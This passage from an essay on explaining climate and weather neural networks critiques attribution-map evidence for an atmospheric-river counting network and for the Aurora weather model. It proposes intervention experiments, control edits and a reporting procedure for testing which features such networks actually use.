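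Climate scientists already use this reasoning to find the causes of errors in their models. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe how Gleckler and colleagues investigated models that implied ocean heat transport in the wrong direction in the Southern Hemisphere. Replacing the simulated effects of clouds on radiation with observed ones corrected the direction, which pointed to the simulated clouds as the source of the error. Another climate model, CESM2, became unstable when simulating the last ice age. It behaved normally again after researchers restored an older version of the part that represents cloud droplets and ice crystals.

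An experiment of this kind shows what causes the outcome in the climate model, but the model may differ from the real atmosphere. The parts of a climate model also interact, so the same change can have a different effect in another model. The case for a physical cause is much stronger if several models that represent the relevant processes differently produce the same result, and if observations show the outcome changing as the models predict.

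## Reasoning about a strategy without a known answer: the atmospheric-river network

Running a climate model experiment on a highlighted region makes sense only if the network uses that region. In the study that used the circles and squares, Mamalakis and colleagues also tried to work out what a network uses when nobody knows the right explanation. Their network counts atmospheric rivers, and they explain their reasoning clearly enough for a reader to check each step.

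### The counting task

The data come from ClimateNet, a collection of simulated days from 1996 to 2013 on which experts outlined atmospheric rivers and tropical cyclones. The network receives three maps of the same area, called channels: the eastward wind and the northward wind at about 1.5 km above sea level, and the total water vapour above each point. It classifies the area as containing zero, one, or two or more atmospheric rivers.

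The researchers had only 456 labelled maps, which is few for a deep network, so they cut each one into six segments of 192 by 192 points. This gave them 2,370 training samples from before 2011 and 366 test samples from later years. The network has eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. It was right on 62% of the test samples.

Whether 62% is good depends on how common each answer is. If 60% of the segments had no river, a network that always answered "zero" would do almost as well. The labels also limit the score, because no network can agree with two experts who count different numbers of rivers on the same map. *Explaining neural networks for detection of tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers* (Radke, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) reports that ClimateNet's labelled maps show only 219 different moments, because several experts labelled most of those moments, sometimes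 very differently.

### From twelve maps to one conclusion

Mamalakis and colleagues examined one segment where the experts had outlined two rivers and the network correctly predicted "two or more". The table describes the maps for the eastward wind.

| Method | Map for "two or more" |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP with the z rule | Very noisy |
| PatternNet, which estimates where the input carries information the network needs | Every area with eastward wind |
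| PatternAttribution | Mainly the wind at one of the two rivers |
| Deep Taylor, LRP with the α1β0 rule | Only positive scores, highest for the winds at both rivers |
| LRP with the composite rule, Deep SHAP | The same winds, more clearly |
| LRP with the composite rule and flat lowest layers | Two bands close to the outlined rivers, with all three channels combined |

Their argument from these maps has five steps:

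1. The noisy maps support no firm conclusion, because gradient shattering is worse in this deeper network.
2. Deep Taylor and α1β0 can't separate evidence for the answer from evidence against it, so their positive signs mean little.
3. The composite rule and Deep SHAP are more informative. The composite rule combines the strengths of two other rules, and Deep SHAP has a sound mathematical basis.
4. The important features form two patterns that line up closely with the outlined rivers.
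5. The maps for the rejected answer, "zero", are just as noisy under the first group of methods. Under the others, they show roughly the same patterns with opposite signs.

They conclude that the network got the right answer from the winds at the two rivers, and that this may make it more trustworthy. They also advise looking at several methods together, which they call a "holistic" approach, while keeping each method's strengths and weaknesses in mind.

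This is better than picking a favourite method, because it uses what the circles and squares showed about each one. But the advice doesn't include a rule for combining the maps or a description of what result would have counted against the conclusion.

### Weak points in the argument

The first step discards more than necessary. Gradient calculates the network's slopes exactly, so a noisy map can correctly describe slopes that vary erratically from point to point. Integrated Gradients is complete if it uses enough steps along its path. The researchers could have added up its scores over each river and over the rest of the segment, then compared these totals with those from other methods. Without such a check, the choice of maps favours methods whose formulas produce smooth pictures, which are easier to recognise as rivers.

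The third step relies on Deep SHAP's theoretical properties, but the proofs apply to exact Shapley values, which Deep SHAP only approximates. Mamalakis and colleagues also list Deep SHAP as vulnerable to gradient shattering in their summary, and on the circles and squares it was about as noisy as Integrated Gradients. Its clear map of the deeper network is therefore surprising, and their account of the noise doesn't explain it.

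The maps that agree also come from closely related methods. Deep Taylor and α1β0 are the same calculation here, and both versions of the composite rule use α1β0 in the convolutional layers, which strongly influence where the scores fall. These four maps therefore provide little more than one independent piece of evidence, and Deep SHAP provides a second. PatternAttribution partly disagrees because it mainly highlights one river.

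The maps for "zero" add little. The α1β0 map takes its sign from the network's score for "zero". More generally, training causes a network to lower its score for "zero" on the same evidence that raises its score for "two or more", whatever that evidence is. Explaining the difference between the scores for "two or more" and "one" would be more useful, because a network that only detected strong winds could reject "zero" without being able to count.

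The conclusion is about the wind, but the evidence hardly separates wind from moisture. As Radke and colleagues point out, the flat rule can't distinguish between input variables, so its two bands could come from any of the channels. The other maps in the table show only the eastward wind. Mamalakis and colleagues also divided each map by its own largest value, so a channel that contributes little to the total looks as vivid as one that contributes a lot.

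### When plausibility is evidence

Mamalakis and colleagues accept that the experts' outlines can't serve as the true explanation, but they count a match with them in the network's favour. This is consistent, since a match can be evidence even if the outlines aren't the true explanation. But a map that highlights the rivers can't raise their trust much unless missing the rivers would have lowered it.

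One point in their favour is that the network learned only from the number of rivers in each segment and never saw the outlines, so its training did not directly reward it for finding the right places.

A match between the map and the rivers is stronger evidence that the network uses the rivers if a network that uses something else would rarely produce one. Suppose a network that uses the rivers produces a matching map 90% of the time. If a network that uses something else does so 10% of the time, a match multiplies the odds in favour of the rivers by nine. But strong eastward winds often accompany rivers outside the tropics, and several of these methods multiply by the input, so they tend to highlight strong winds whatever the network does. If a network that uses something else produces a matching map 80% of the time, a match multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

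Researchers could estimate the second figure by applying the same methods to networks with random weights, or to networks trained on shuffled answers, and counting how often the maps still highlight rivers.

Radke and colleagues' study shows how easily a plausible reading of an explanation can be wrong. They trained two other networks on ClimateNet to mark every grid point as river, cyclone or background, and explained them with the z rule. The relevant winds were mostly strong ones, which they note could plausibly have meant that the network considered only stronger winds. But the inputs were standardised, so winds close to the average had values close to zero, and the z rule assigns no relevance to inputs of zero. When they added 10 to every standardised input and retrained the network, it performed about as well and weak winds became relevant too. The retrained network is not the same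 network, but the original lack of relevance at average values was very probably an artefact.

The same thing happened with air pressure at sea level. At first it seemed almost irrelevant to atmospheric rivers, which the researchers found plausible because the rivers weren't visible in the pressure maps. After the change in scaling, the pressure scores formed long bands along the rivers, and the researchers took this as a sign that the network used the shape of the pressure field. If both results would have seemed reasonable, we can't use that to decide which is right.

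Researchers can even use an expert's expectations to excuse a network's mistakes. In one case, Radke and colleagues' network marked an atmospheric river in the North Atlantic that the expert had not outlined. They looked at the evidence the network had used and argued that a human could have labelled the area the same way. They may be right, since experts differ so much. But if agreement with the expert supports the network and disagreement suggests that the expert missed something, the comparison is hardly a test of the network.

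A plausible map is better evidence when researchers state a specific expectation before seeing it. They could do this with the network's errors, which number about 139 in the test set. If the network counts atmospheric rivers by their winds, then wherever it predicted one river and the experts outlined two, its map should highlight the wind at only one of them. If the map highlights both equally, it doesn't explain the count.

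### Rival strategies

At least three other strategies could produce similar maps. The network might rely on the moisture in the rivers, on wind and moisture together, or on the large-scale weather around the rivers.

Moisture is a serious candidate because atmospheric rivers are, by definition, bands of water vapour. Radke and colleagues found it to be the most relevant variable for their main network. They also retrained that network with fewer inputs and measured the overlap between its rivers and the experts'. The overlap was 41.0% with moisture and both winds, and 39.8% with moisture alone. This difference of 1.2 points is small, since changing a training setting moved the score by half a point. A network can therefore find rivers almost as well without wind. But this doesn't show that the counting network ignores wind, and Radke and colleagues did not report a network with wind alone.

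Vapour transport is the movement of water vapour by the wind, so it depends on both wind and moisture. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) describes an internal feature of a weather network that is strongly active where vapour transport is high and does not simply respond to moisture. The illustration covers only one event, off the western United States, but it suggests that networks can learn to combine wind and moisture.

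The large-scale background could matter because jet streams and storms outside the tropics affect where atmospheric rivers form and what shape they take. *Application of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Detecting Extreme Weather* (2016) shows rivers that an early classifier missed when a rotating storm system was next to them. The storm may have caused these misses directly or by changing the river's shape.

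### Proposed tests

Editing the input should affect the network's scores differently depending on which strategy it uses. The tests below are proposals for the counting network, not experiments that Mamalakis and colleagues report. The table gives the expected change in the score for "two or more" minus the score for "zero". The first three edits start from a segment with two rivers.

| If the network relies on | Replace the winds in both rivers | Dry out both rivers | Keep the rivers, change the surroundings | Paste both rivers into a river-free segment |
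|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind at the rivers | Falls | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| Moisture at the rivers | Little change | Falls | Little change | Rises |
| Wind and moisture together | Falls | Falls | Little change | Rises |
| The large-scale background | Little change | Little change | Falls | Little change |

A network that adds separate effects of wind and moisture would give the same pattern as one that needs both at once. To tell the two networks apart, a scientist also has to replace wind and moisture together. Suppose the score is 4 with both in place, 1 with only the wind, 1 with only the moisture, and 0 with neither. Separate effects would add up to 2, so the other 2 units come from the combination. As with a²b, any division of those 2 units between wind and moisture is a convention, so the question of whether the score comes from wind or moisture has no complete answer.

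Removing one river at a time would test whether the network counts. If it does, its answer should change from "two or more" to "one", whichever river is removed. This would also test PatternAttribution's map, which implies that one river mattered much more than the other. A network that only adds up the area of windy or wet air might answer "two or more" for one very large river, so it would also be useful to compare the network's answers for a segment with one large river and a segment with two small ones.

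Any edit can create weather that could never occur. Drying out an atmospheric river while keeping its winds breaks the physical link between moisture and wind, and a pasted patch can leave an edge that a convolutional network detects. Blending the edges helps, as does running a control edit that swaps one river-free patch for another of the same shape. If the control edit changes the output as much as removing a river does, the network is reacting to the editing.

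The background test needs a similar control. The scientist can put the two rivers into surroundings from another day with two rivers, then into surroundings from a day with none. Both edits leave a seam, so if the score falls only in the second case, that suggests the content of the background matters.

Pasted rivers should also come from the same hemisphere and a similar latitude. Radke and colleagues' average maps show rivers running from southwest to northeast in the Northern Hemisphere and from northwest to southeast in the Southern. The network might fail to detect a pasted river just because it slants the wrong way.

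Researchers already run experiments like these on weather networks. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) studies the atmospheric river behind the 2017 emergency at the Oroville Dam in California. The experiment changes the temperatures at the start of the forecast and tracks the effect on moisture. The forecast from a conventional physics-based model became moister, as expected in warmer air. Two of the networks, Pangu and GraphCast, showed a similar increase over most of the area, but another, SFNO, showed almost no change in moisture. A direct intervention can reveal differences between networks that make the same kind of forecast.

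*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) combines the two approaches on Aurora, a large weather network from Microsoft. For the Great Storm of 1987, LRP scores concentrated on the head of the storm and its fronts. The researchers then masked the highest-scoring 1% of points in that area and measured how much the forecast changed.

### Checking whether two methods really disagree

The protocol that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026 for tracing a disagreement has four steps in all:

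1. Check for the same output and level of detail.
2. Compare the baselines and the treatment of absent features.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a more expensive run, using more samples or steps.
4. Call the difference a real disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for it.

Few of the differences between the river maps pass this check. Comparisons between the flat version of the composite rule and the other methods fail the first step, because the flat version combines the channels. Gradient measures sensitivity and PatternNet estimates information, so neither calculates the same quantity as Deep SHAP.

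The composite rule and Deep SHAP use different baselines at the second step. The composite rule gives no credit to an input of zero, which here is the channel's average over all places and days. For ClimateNet's water vapour, this average is about 19 kg per square metre, which is far too dry a baseline for much of the tropics and too moist for the poles. Deep SHAP takes its baseline from the training data instead. If the two maps had conflicted over a dry region, the different baselines could have been the reason.

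The third step is harder for LRP, which has no sample size to increase and no exact value to approach. For such methods, the check can rule out some possible causes of a difference but can't measure the error.

Even if two methods fail the check, we can still use their maps to choose an experiment. PatternAttribution and the composite rule define importance differently, and only one of them assigns much relevance to the second river. Removing that river from the input would show whether the network's prediction depends on it.

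### A procedure for the river network

The following procedure puts direct tests at the centre and uses attribution maps mainly to decide what to test.

1. **Fix the question.** For example: does the score for "two or more", minus the score for "one", depend on the wind in each river, the moisture in each river, or the surroundings? This specifies the output and divides the input into five groups.
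2. **Match the method to the question.** With five groups there are only 32 combinations of original and replaced values, so 32 runs are enough to calculate exact Shapley values for a given set of replacements. The same runs show the effect of replacing each group alone and of every combination, which a single list of Shapley values would hide.
3. **Check for known distortions.** If a map suggested the groups, compare it with the wind and moisture fields themselves and with maps from networks that have random weights. A map that looks much the same in all of these cases is weak evidence about what the network learned. Repeat the runs with other replacement values to see whether the signs hold.
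4. **Intervene on many samples.** Write down what each rival strategy predicts, then run the edits and their controls. Include samples that the network got wrong, since a strategy should explain its mistakes too.
5. **Report what remains undetermined.** This includes any effect that belongs to wind and moisture jointly, any result that changes with the replacement values, and any edit whose control also changed the output.

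The report should also state the settings used. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist includes the exact output being explained, how features were grouped, the baseline, the number of samples, and the known failures that could apply.

A finding from this procedure might read: "In most segments with two rivers, replacing the moisture in either river with nearby values changed the network's answer to 'one', while replacing the winds rarely did." This claim is narrower than saying the network uses physically sensible features, but another researcher can repeat the test and find out if the claim is wrong.

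### Applying this to a large weather model

The counting network has one small set of outputs, but a global weather model predicts many variables at every point, height and time step. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) presents software that lets scientists explain such forecasts interactively. The software works with Aurora and offers four methods, including Gradient, Integrated Gradients and RISE. The user must choose a variable, height, time and place before running any of them, which enforces the first step of the procedure.

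Their example is a forecast of humidity over Zurich, about 1.5 km above sea level, in July 2024. Integrated Gradients gave positive scores to temperatures southeast of the city and negative scores to an area near Lyon. RISE highlighted similar regions. The researchers say this agreement increases confidence that the pattern is not just a product of the baseline path in Integrated Gradients.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because both methods use the same baseline, a blurred copy of the weather map. RISE doesn't follow a path, so the agreement helps rule out an artefact of the path, but not one of the baseline. The blur has a width of 2.5 degrees, or about 280 km from north to south. It would leave a weather pattern thousands of kilometres across almost unchanged, so both methods would give that pattern little credit. The forecast could therefore depend on the large-scale background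 even though the two maps match.

The methods also fail the first step of Sarpong and Commey's check. Integrated Gradients scores each height separately, whereas RISE masks the whole column of air and gives one score per location. RISE also has a large random error. Two independent runs with 1,024 masks each had an average correlation of only 0.68, up from 0.06 with 32 masks. A difference of that size between RISE and Integrated Gradients could be due entirely to the random masks.

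Koprolin and colleagues ran other technical checks. For humidity over the Alps, the Integrated Gradients scores added up to the change in the forecast to within about 1%. When they randomised all of Aurora's weights, every method's maps lost nearly all their structure. They call such tests necessary but not sufficient for scientific validity.

Completeness also doesn't apply to the map that users see. Aurora receives the weather at two moments, six hours apart, and the scores add up only when both are included. The software shows only the scores for the later moment, partly because early tests suggested that this made the maps easier to interpret. This is reasonable for a display, but it favours plausibility and could hide contributions from the earlier moment.

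The researchers then compare the maps with the weather. The highlighted area to the south was slightly warmer than its surroundings, but they warn that this visual match is not enough to establish a physical mechanism. For forecasts further ahead, the highlighted areas moved to western France and northern Spain, and the wind was blowing from there towards Zurich.

The shift is better evidence than the match with warm air, because it allows a numerical prediction. Air moving at 10 metres per second travels 216 km in six hours, so if the network follows the air, the important area should move upwind by about that distance with each step. The scientist could calculate the expected positions from the winds before looking at the maps.

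Scientists could also test directly whether the humidity forecast depends on the air southeast of Zurich by running Aurora with and without extra warmth there. Warming other areas of the same size by the same amount would show whether the forecast is especially sensitive to the highlighted one. Repeating the test with a smooth change several thousand kilometres wide could reveal background effects that a blurred baseline would miss.
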